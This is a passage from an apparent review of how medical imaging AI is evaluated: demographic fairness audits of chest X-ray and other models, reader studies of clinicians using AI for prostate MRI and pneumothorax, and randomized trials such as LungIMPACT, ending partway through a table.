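If a diagnostic model uses race, sex or age as a shortcut, its developer can try to remove that information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether this works and whether the benefit holds at another hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. Some of the training methods give more weight to under-represented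 groups. Others train a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and penalize the first network when the prediction is correct.

The corrections worked on new images from the same hospital. A standard network for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Corrected networks closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

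The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the US, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate on the Boston data were also more accurate on the other collections, but those that were fairer in Boston were often not fairer elsewhere. For effusion, the fairness gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap on outside data. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

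Error rates that are similar for men and women on one dataset can diverge on another. A network trained on CheXpert misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert images. On images from Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Averaged over 42 comparisons, choosing the network whose features least predicted a patient's group gave smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Developers can measure how well features predict group before release, though the finding is an average and may not hold in every case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues picked a new threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold could see different gaps. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises training models on local data where there is enough of it,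 according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

The corrections also had a drawback. For the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 when patients were grouped by age.

### Audits of foundation models

Pretraining on more varied data has not removed these gaps. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) audited 13 public encoders, including DINOv3 and several medical ones. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier for each finding, which gave 117 chest X-ray models and 16 for skin and retinal images. They then set one threshold per model, aiming for 80% sensitivity.

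When patients from all hospitals were pooled, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models, but it did not in any model within either of the two hospitals with recorded race. The pooled differences may partly have been differences between hospitals, since all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford.

False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 scans without the finding in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the median sensitivity was 70% and the false-alarm rate 28% for White patients, compared with 50% and 13% for Hispanic patients.

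These results suggest that the differences between groups come more from the threshold than from the models' ability to rank patients, but they do not prove that the models rank all groups equally well. The median AUROC gap in Boston was 0.060, smaller than the gap of about 0.082 that a typical test could have detected. The retinal test was similarly limited because it included only 244 Asian patients. It found no significant differences by race in detecting glaucoma, but the median gap in false-alarm rates between age bands was 42 percentage points.

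Lotfinia and colleagues also found a statistical fault that can make audits overstate the gaps between groups. The gap between the best and worst groups is never negative, so chance alone produces one, and repeated images of the same patient make the problem worse. When they shuffled the race labels at random, a test that treated every image as independent found a significant false-alarm gap 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that resampled whole patients. Even so, 16 of the 21 published error-rate gaps that they rechecked in chest X-ray studies remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images.

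*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists at detecting several conditions, but its rate of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did. If Black patients made up the same share of these images as of the full CheXpert collection, only about 36 images were of Black patients, so the size of the race gap is very uncertain.

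In their larger test on PadChest, a Spanish collection, miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. The age gap reached 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which appeared in only 163 images.

Results from brain MRI look more reassuring. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar AUROCs across age, sex and race for cancer, dementia and two other conditions. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers on two types of MRI sequence, and most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. But this audit compared only AUROCs, which would not have revealed the effusion gap at Stanford.

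General chatbots allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change the patient's stated race and keep the rest of the case the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports 123,552 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy by race or sex with basic prompts, and none when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step. In a separate count by race and ethnicity alone, Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances of significantly lower accuracy.

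### The dispute over causes

An audit can measure a performance gap between patient groups without explaining it. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the 2021 study could not show whether its models were biased, because its test labels may have contained the same errors as its training labels. Suppose a group has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors have wrongly recorded 20 of the ill patients as healthy. Model A detects disease as well in those 20 as in the other 80 ill patients. Model B has learned the doctors' mistake and classifies all 20 as healthy.

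| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Healthy patients flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured sensitivity (80 recorded as ill) | 90% | 90% |
| Measured false-alarm rate (120 recorded as healthy) | 23% | 8% |

If the other groups have accurate records and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the audit will flag Model A and pass Model B, which misses 28% of the disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that their labels might carry doctors' biases. They saw this as a reason to expect the models to amplify underdiagnosis, while Bernhardt and colleagues saw it as a reason to doubt the measurement. Both concerns are reasonable, and finding out which applies requires better labels.

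Biased labels do more damage when a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in the training data. When the groups were hard to distinguish, performance did not fall significantly, because the model could learn the correct rule from the other group. The easier the groups were to distinguish, the more performance fell for the mislabelled group. A model's ability to recognise race could therefore be harmful even if race has no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

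Outlines of organs and tumours have the same problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) uses the term "Biased Ruler" for flawed reference outlines that distort the measured gaps between age groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for suspect labels by comparing them with the model's confident predictions, a method that needs no clean reference. Correcting the bias is harder, because someone must first identify which group has the cleaner labels.

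Differences between the patients themselves explain some gaps. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A network that learns this pattern may be more likely to label young people's X-rays normal. Glocker and colleagues tested such explanations by resampling the test images so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for the other groups. The effusion gap remained, with a sensitivity of 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients.

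Image acquisition may also contribute. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found that X-rays taken from front to back were more likely to be labelled with common abnormalities, even after adjusting for age and sex. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way staff take X-rays affects how well AI recognises race, and that accounting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias. Acquisition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, the race gap in false alarms was still significant in 88 of 117 models.

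That leaves the possibility that models use demographic information to make diagnoses. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the part of a model's features that a linear formula could use to predict a given characteristic, then measuring how far the diagnostic AUROC falls.

| Characteristic removed | AUROC for predicting it | Fall in diagnostic AUROC |
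|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race strongly but hardly relied on them, at least linearly. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered the diagnostic AUROC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps by sex or age.

This result and the 2024 finding that removing demographic information improves fairness don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. Yang, Zhang and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold. Kim and colleagues edited frozen features and compared AUROCs. A more flexible classifier could still recover race from the edited features with an AUROC of 0.91.

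Pretraining seems a less likely cause. Lotfinia and colleagues found a median race gap in false alarms of about 9 percentage points using an encoder with random weights, and nearly 10 using encoders pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category. The cause more likely lies in the images, the labels or the classifier trained on them.

### Whether to equalize error rates

A developer can close a gap between groups by making the software worse for the group it serves best. In the Stanford example, raising the threshold for White patients until their sensitivity fell to 71% would equalize the miss rates. The software would then miss 60 more effusions per 1,000 among White patients, and no Black patient would benefit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that common fairness methods tend to cause it. *Open Challenges on Fairness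 of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that levelling down in medicine may violate the duty to do no harm.

When the gap comes from shifted scores, sensitivity can be equalized without lowering it for the better-served group. The hospital could lower the threshold for Black patients until their sensitivity reached 77%. Because the two groups' curves are similar, this would produce roughly 50 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy scans, a trade-off the hospital already accepts for White patients. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds work.

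Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds for racial groups. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, people may describe themselves differently at different times, and thresholds estimated from small groups are unreliable. Combining two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands and three types of insurance would also require 96 thresholds. Separate thresholds for each X-ray view avoid most of these objections because they do not depend on the patient's race.

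Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a gap in how well a model ranks patients, and age gaps are often of this kind. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 chest X-ray models. For these gaps, the alternative to levelling down is "levelling up", or improving results for the worst-served group, for example with better labels or more varied training data.

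*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, a small study, gives some support for this. It compared models on 32 matched pairs of Black and White patients. A model trained only on White patients had significantly lower Dice scores for Black patients, and training on an equal mix gave the best results for both groups. A hospital can also require a minimum sensitivity for every group instead of equal rates, which removes the incentive to make the software worse for any group.

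### Children and countries with little data

Children are nearly absent from two of the largest US collections. Yang, Liu and colleagues counted no images of patients under 18 in MIMIC-CXR and 103 among more than 223,000 in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, about 5% of images are of children. Software trained on adults can still be useful for children, but it may need different thresholds. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* found that new thresholds improved a commercial adult product's performance on children, especially younger ones. The children were mostly European and each disease appeared in only a few of them, so the new thresholds need testing elsewhere.

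Evidence from poorer countries is even more limited. None of the chest X-ray collections in these audits comes from Africa or a low-income country. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patient groups in only one collection from outside the United States and Europe, the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR, where the sex gap in false alarms was significant in 36 of 90 models. VinDr-CXR's 3,000 test images come from two hospitals and have no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not account for repeated images of the same person. Neither VinDr-CXR nor PadChest records race or ethnicity, so researchers cannot repeat the American race comparisons on them.

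## Reader studies of clinicians working with AI

External tests and audits measure software on its own, but in most hospitals a clinician sees the output and makes the decision. Clinicians can ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice, so accurate software does not guarantee more accurate diagnoses. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without AI, which shows how the software changes their answers.

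### The multi-reader, multi-case design

In a typical reader study, many clinicians read many scans whose diagnoses the researchers already know. For *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), Twilt, Saha and colleagues recruited 61 readers from 17 countries to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans from 360 men. Of these men, 122 had clinically significant cancer, meaning a tumour in grade group 2 or higher on the Gleason scale, which pathologists use to rate how aggressive a tumour looks.

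Each reader assessed 60 of the scans twice, four weeks apart. In the first session, half of the scans came with the AI's output. In the second, the other half did, and the scans appeared in a new order. The gap, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. Mixing scans with and without the output in each session stops practice or fatigue from favouring either condition.

*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a weaker design, in which 111 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it. The average score rose from 597 to 619, and the time per image fell from about 66 seconds to 39. The AI may have caused both changes, but the second set may also have been easier, and the radiologists had already practised on the first.

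The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and cases. If R readers each read the same C cases, the uncertainty in the average change in accuracy is roughly

variance = V_readers ÷ R + V_cases ÷ C + V_rest ÷ (R × C)

V_readers measures how much the AI's effect differs between readers, V_cases how much it differs between cases, and V_rest the remaining variation. Suppose there are 60 readers and 60 cases, and the corresponding standard deviations are 3, 20 and 40 percentage points. The standard error is then 2.7 points. An analyst who treated the 3,600 pairs of readings as independent would get 0.7 points, and could mistake a chance difference of 2 points for a real effect. Doubling the number of readers would reduce the 2.7-point standard error only to 2.6, while doubling the number of cases would reduce it to 1.9. Twilt and colleagues used the Obuchowski–Rockette method,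 which accounts for reader and case variation in AUROC in a similar way.

### Prostate MRI with and without AI

Doctors use MRI to decide which men with suspected prostate cancer need a biopsy. Radiologists score each scan from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy.

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI*, published by the PI-CAI consortium in July 2024, compared AI with radiologists working alone. The study used 10,207 scans from the Netherlands and Norway. The AI detected significant cancer better than a group of 62 radiologists, who read 400 of the scans. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) later used the same readings to measure how often radiologists agree, in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*. Two randomly chosen radiologists agreed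 on whether a scan was positive 89% of the time when the man had significant cancer, but only 66% when he did not.

Twilt and colleagues gave readers the PI-CAI system, which marked suspicious areas on the scan and rated each patient from 1 to 10.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without AI | 0.882 | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| Readers with AI | 0.916 | 96.8% | 50.1% |
| AI alone | 0.947 | – | – |

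Sensitivity and specificity are for a PI-RADS score of 3 or more. All three gains for the readers were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity amounts to only about three more cancers found among the 360 men. The AI also had an advantage, since 286 of the men came from three hospitals that had supplied its training data.

Estimates of the benefit vary among smaller studies. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers used a commercial AI product on 100 consecutive patients. Their AUROC was 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without, and they agreed with each other no more often with AI than without it. With only 26 significant cancers, the study was probably too small to rule out a gain like the one Twilt and colleagues found.

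*Prostate AI Boosts Cancer Detection by 16%* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger gain. In a study of 12 radiologists and 247 scans, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, sensitivity rose by an average of 15.8%. Twilt and colleagues' readers could not have improved that much, because they already caught 94% of the cancers without AI.

### The October 2026 prostate study

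The PI-CAI researchers next ran an external validation of a newer model, PI-CAI-2B, on men from three earlier clinical trials. The study, SCARLET-1, tested the AI alone and appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. The table combines the plan Saha and colleagues published in advance with results from Hall (2026), *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, and Yesil (2026), *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*.

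| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Diagnosis, 18 cities in 11 countries | Screening, Stockholm | Screening, London area |
| Patients | 476 | 1,108 | 390 |
| Significant cancer | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| AI agreed with the final diagnosis | 83.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Estimate for an average radiologist | 67.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |

The final diagnosis came from a biopsy where there was one, and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. In each group, between 33% and 67% of the men had a normal-looking MRI and neither a biopsy nor follow-up. If the AI found a cancer that the radiologists had overlooked in one of these men, that would count as an error. Saha and colleagues therefore tested whether the AI was "interchangeable" with a radiologist, meaning it agreed with the final diagnosis at least as often as an average radiologist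 would, within a margin of 5 percentage points. The AI met this standard in all three groups.

The 15-point advantage over radiologists in PRIME is less impressive than it looks. The radiologists' figure is a projection from the 62 PI-CAI readers, who never saw these scans. They had agreed with the final diagnosis on 89.5% of scans with significant cancer and 58.1% of scans without it, so at a prevalence of 30% the estimate is

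0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

The radiologists and the AI also used different kinds of threshold. The radiologists used a PI-RADS score of 3, which catches most cancers but raises many false alarms. The AI used the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Saha and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.85 at the same 30% prevalence, and it agreed with the final diagnosis 77% of the time at that threshold. Agreement fell to 67%, about the same as the radiologists', when the model's threshold was set to match their specificity. Much of the AI's advantage in PRIME may therefore come from the choice of threshold.

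Agreement is also a weak measure in the London group, where calling every scan negative would score about 96%, higher than both the AI and the radiologists. The AUROCs are more informative and show that the model ranks patients well at hospitals it was not trained on.

The AI's usefulness at a fixed threshold varied. Hall reports a sensitivity of 73–76% and a specificity of 88–90% at a stricter setting. In Stockholm, the AI found 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Saha and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose a threshold to suit its patients and biopsy capacity.

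Image quality affected the AUROC more than the patients' age or ethnicity did. Yesil reports an AUROC of 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones. The AUROC was below 0.80 at 7 of the 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because the PRIME cities averaged only 26 patients each.

The PARADIGM trial will study the same question in new patients. It aims to recruit 500 men, and a radiologist and an AI system will read each scan without seeing the other's result, according to EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection*. The radiologist will then review the AI's output and write a merged report, which will let researchers measure how often the AI changes a radiologist's mind. British hospitals may adopt such software before the results are available. In December 2026, NICE, which advises the National Health Service, recommended five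 AI tools for prostate MRI in draft guidance, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

### Which readers benefit

The prostate studies offer some evidence that AI helps inexperienced readers most. In Twilt and colleagues' study, AUROC rose by 0.053 among nonexperts and 0.018 among experts, and nonexperts with AI did better than experts without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* reports a similar pattern, but with only three readers. For chest imaging, the review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* found some studies that support this pattern and others that contradict it.

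*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI changed individual radiologists' accuracy, using 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, and their error was the distance from a reference probability. The effect of AI ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

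Some of that range is noise, because each radiologist read only 60 cases. After a correction for noise, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which half a radiologist would be in.

A radiologist's accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor of how much AI helped. Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false link appeared between poor skill and large benefit. Chance can produce such a link. If a radiologist's typical error is 10 points but an unlucky run of cases without AI gives an error of 13, the next run, with AI, will probably be close to 10, so the AI seems to have helped by 3 points even if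 it did nothing.

One likely reason experience predicts so little is that it has two opposing effects. Experienced readers make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, but they may also be better at recognising when it is wrong. Here are two invented readers using software that is right 85% of the time.

| | Inexperienced reader | Experienced reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 80% | 87% |
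| Cases where the reader is wrong and the AI is right | 15% | 8% |
| Share of that correct advice accepted | 60% | 50% |
| Cases where the reader is right and the AI is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that wrong advice accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy with AI | 83% | 90% |

With AI, both readers become 3 percentage points more accurate. The inexperienced reader corrects mistakes in 9% of cases and makes new ones in 6%, while the experienced reader corrects 4% and adds 1%. A hospital that gave AI only to its junior staff would miss half the benefit and still get most of the new mistakes. The result could easily be reversed with different software or a different disease, which may be why the published studies conflict.

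### Correct advice that readers reject

The readers in Twilt and colleagues' study would have done better, on average, if they had copied the AI's score. Assistance closed only about half of the gap between their unaided AUROC and the AI's. Nonexperts in particular often stuck with their false positives when the AI disagreed, which the researchers attribute to a fear of missing cancer. That fear is reasonable in a clinic, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

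The way the software presented its results may have contributed. Its 1-to-10 rating did not match the PI-RADS scale, and readers had practised on only six example scans. The rating was also of little help in borderline cases. When the AI rated a scan 6, readers chose the uncertain middle score of 3 more often with AI (29%) than without it (24%).

When radiologists fail to improve with AI, the reason is more likely to be trust in their own ability than distrust of the software, according to the review of chest imaging. The review cites an experiment in which physicians were generally as willing to take advice from AI as from people, and those with less experience were more likely to accept it.

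One proposed remedy is to let the AI decide cases where its confidence is highest and leave the rest to radiologists. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* simulated this with PI-CAI data and found that specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2% with similar sensitivity. But the simulation used scans from hospitals like those where the AI was trained. A radiologist's reluctance to follow the AI could prevent mistakes on the degraded scans in SCARLET-1.

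### Wrong advice that readers accept

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead a clinician to accept a false alarm or to overlook disease because the software did not flag it.

To measure automation bias, researchers can show readers some scans with correct AI output, some with deliberately wrong output and some with none, without revealing which outputs are wrong. The important comparison is between wrong output and no output on the same scans, because comparing wrong output with correct output would mix the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

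*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments on incorrect advice. In a mammography study from Cologne, inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to incorrect AI suggestions. In the other experiment, expert physicians wrote the advice, but labelling it as AI-generated lowered accuracy when it was wrong. This result separates the effect of the label from the quality of the advice and suggests that some clinicians check a machine's suggestion less carefully than a colleague's.

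Yu and colleagues studied an AI model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Larger AI errors led to worse results for all findings combined and for about half of the individual findings. Natural errors are more realistic, but they tend to occur on images that radiologists also find hard.

Studies that plant errors in the software's output show how easily wrong advice misleads readers, but not whether the software does more good than harm, because that depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 6 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, readers gain 4.2 points on average. In an experiment where 30% of the outputs are wrong, the same readers would lose 4.8 points. Gains and losses cancel out when one output in six is wrong.

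### A pneumothorax study with only correct AI output

In April 2026, Cırıl and colleagues showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays online, ten with a pneumothorax and ten without. The physicians first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the output of hChestXR, the product that Damar and Yaman tested against CT, and said whether they would order a CT scan. CT had confirmed every diagnosis, and the researchers used only X-rays that the software had read correctly.

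The study therefore measured the benefit of correct advice and could not measure automation bias. Cırıl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how physicians respond to AI errors. They still suggest that some inconsistent answers might reflect automation bias, although no physician saw a wrong output. In Damar and Yaman's patients, the software missed about 9% of pneumothoraces. A physician who was reassured when the software flagged nothing could miss these too, but the 2026 study did not measure how often that would happen.

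The main result concerns the five X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax. Physicians identified it 54.8% of the time on their own, and Cırıl and colleagues report that "capture" rose to 85.0% with AI. They counted a case as captured if the physician either saw the pneumothorax at first or ordered a CT after seeing the AI's output, so the rate could not fall with AI. The 54.8% also excludes another 15.8% of readings, in which physicians were unsure at first and said they would order a CT. Including these raises the starting figure to 70.6% and cuts the improvement from 30 points to 14.

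Physicians in the study also said they would order more CT scans after seeing the AI's output (26.7%, compared with 8.1% before). This figure is unreliable, because 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other and the survey had no option for "the AI made me order a CT". Without the contradictory answers, the rise was from 11.5% to 16.7%. Even so, 80.5% of the physicians said such software could reduce unnecessary CT scans.

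The most useful result may be the evidence that physicians underuse correct alerts. Physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" in 339 readings of the subtle cases. After a correct alert, they ordered a CT in 211 of those readings but not in the other 128 (38%). Some may have accepted the alert but thought a CT was unnecessary, because the survey did not ask for a revised diagnosis.

### How the laboratory differs from the clinic

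Like many test sets for software alone, reader studies usually include far more disease than clinicians see on a normal working day. A third of the men in Twilt and colleagues' study had significant cancer, and half of the X-rays in the pneumothorax study were positive. Readers who notice this may flag more scans than they would at work.

The benefit of a given improvement also depends on prevalence. If the improvements that Twilt and colleagues found applied to 1,000 men, of whom 34% had significant cancer, AI would help readers find 8 or 9 more cancers and avoid 22 false alarms. At the 4% prevalence of the London screening group, it would help them find one more cancer and avoid 33 false alarms.

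Readers in a study know that their answers will not affect a patient, so they have less reason to fear missing a cancer. They also have no queue of waiting patients. Cırıl and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on automation when they are under time pressure or have a lot to think about. Studies done without these pressures may therefore underestimate automation bias.

Missing information can make readers without AI look worse than they are. Twilt and colleagues gave their readers each man's age, prostate volume and blood test result, but the readers could not consult colleagues as they would in a hospital. The original hospital reports on the same 360 men suggest that the setting may matter. They gave 171 of the men a PI-RADS score of 1 or 2. Even if the reports had missed 12 of the 122 significant cancers, they would have correctly cleared 159 of the 238 other men, a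 specificity of 67%. The study's readers reached 47% without AI and 50% with it.

The comparison favours the original radiologists, who had a fuller set of MRI images and whose scores helped determine which men had a biopsy. But the gap is several times larger than the improvement from AI. Companies use reader studies to support applications to regulators. A hospital reading one should check whether the unaided readers performed as well as its own radiologists do. It also can't tell from two sessions a few weeks apart whether its radiologists would lose skill after years of working with AI.

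## Randomized trials in patient care

A randomized trial in patient care follows what happens to patients, whereas a reader study ends when the radiologists submit their answers. Researchers randomly choose which patients, days or hospitals get the AI, so the groups should differ only by chance. If patient outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the cause.

Comparing a hospital before and after it installs AI doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital introduced AI. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway, so the evaluation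 couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI.

### What to randomize and what to measure

Randomizing individual patients is the simplest method and gets the most information from each one, but it works badly for software that reorders a reading list. If the AI moves one patient's X-ray to the top, everyone else, including the comparison group, waits a little longer, which makes the benefit look bigger than it is. Randomizing whole days avoids much of this.

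Other tools affect a whole team. Doctors treating a stroke need to know whether to expect an alert, so researchers may randomize hospitals instead of individual patients. But patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more of them to reach the same precision.

Researchers must also choose an endpoint, the main result they will compare. Process measures describe steps in care, such as the time until a scan or the share of patients who complete an eye examination. Health outcomes describe what happens to the patient, such as death, disability or loss of sight. MASAI's interval cancer rate falls between the two. Trials that use process measures give results sooner and need fewer patients, but a faster step helps only if it leads to better or earlier treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI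 for detecting poor blood supply to the heart and found that most studies measured accuracy, few measured the effect on workflow, and fewer still measured patient outcomes or cost.

### LungIMPACT: reordering the chest X-ray list

The LungIMPACT trial, published by Woznitza and colleagues in March 2026, tested whether lung cancer is diagnosed sooner when AI software flags suspicious chest X-rays to be read first. NICE had named it as the only study likely to answer important clinical questions about such software. Between July 2023 and December 2024, five NHS trusts in England took 97,731 X-rays that family doctors had requested for adults. The researchers analysed 93,326 of them after excluding those with data or randomization problems.

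Qure.ai's commercial software qXR processed every X-ray, and in both arms the radiologist or radiographer writing the report could see its marks. The arms differed only in the order of the list. On randomly chosen weekdays at each trust, the software also alerted staff so they could read the abnormal X-rays first.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
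| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, but no later step was significantly faster. The ratio of average times with and without prioritization was 0.97 for CT (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02) and 0.98 for diagnosis (0.83 to 1.16). The overall time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many later scans done for unrelated reasons.

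Thirteen hours is only about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis, and Woznitza and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a saving of ten days. An earlier report could save ten days only by triggering other changes, such as a CT before the patient went home, which seldom happened. English guidance recommends a CT on the same day if possible and within 72 hours at most. In the prioritization arm, only 88 patients had a CT on the same day and 241 had one within 72 hours, compared with 84 and 236 in the other arm. The trusts had limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests, and the typical national wait for a chest CT was 15 days.

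The earlier radioX trial, by some of the same researchers, changed more of the pathway. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 lung cancers.

Some of LungIMPACT's 13-hour gain may also have arisen because prioritization delayed reports in the comparison group. A typical report took about two days, so X-rays from a day without prioritization could still be waiting when the next day's alerts arrived. Staff who read the flagged X-rays first would then have delayed the older ones.

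Although the result was negative, a larger share of patients had a CT within 14 days in the prioritization arm (1,452 of 42,833, or 3.4%) than in the other arm (1,314 of 44,112, or 3.0%). The median times do not reflect this difference because they include only patients who had a CT. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce among independent patients, but patients seen on the same day are not fully independent, and this was not a planned endpoint. The number of cancers and their stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly between the arms.

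Both arms of LungIMPACT had the AI's marks, so the trial did not test whether AI helps staff find more cancers. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that services like these should leave out prioritization, which adds cost and complexity. The conclusion is weaker for hospitals with long reporting delays, where an X-ray that would otherwise wait a month could be reported weeks sooner if it moved to the top of the list.

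### Cancers the AI flagged and the report did not

Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients across both arms. Woznitza and colleagues later grouped these patients by whether the X-ray was normal according to the AI and the radiology report.

| AI result | Radiology report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
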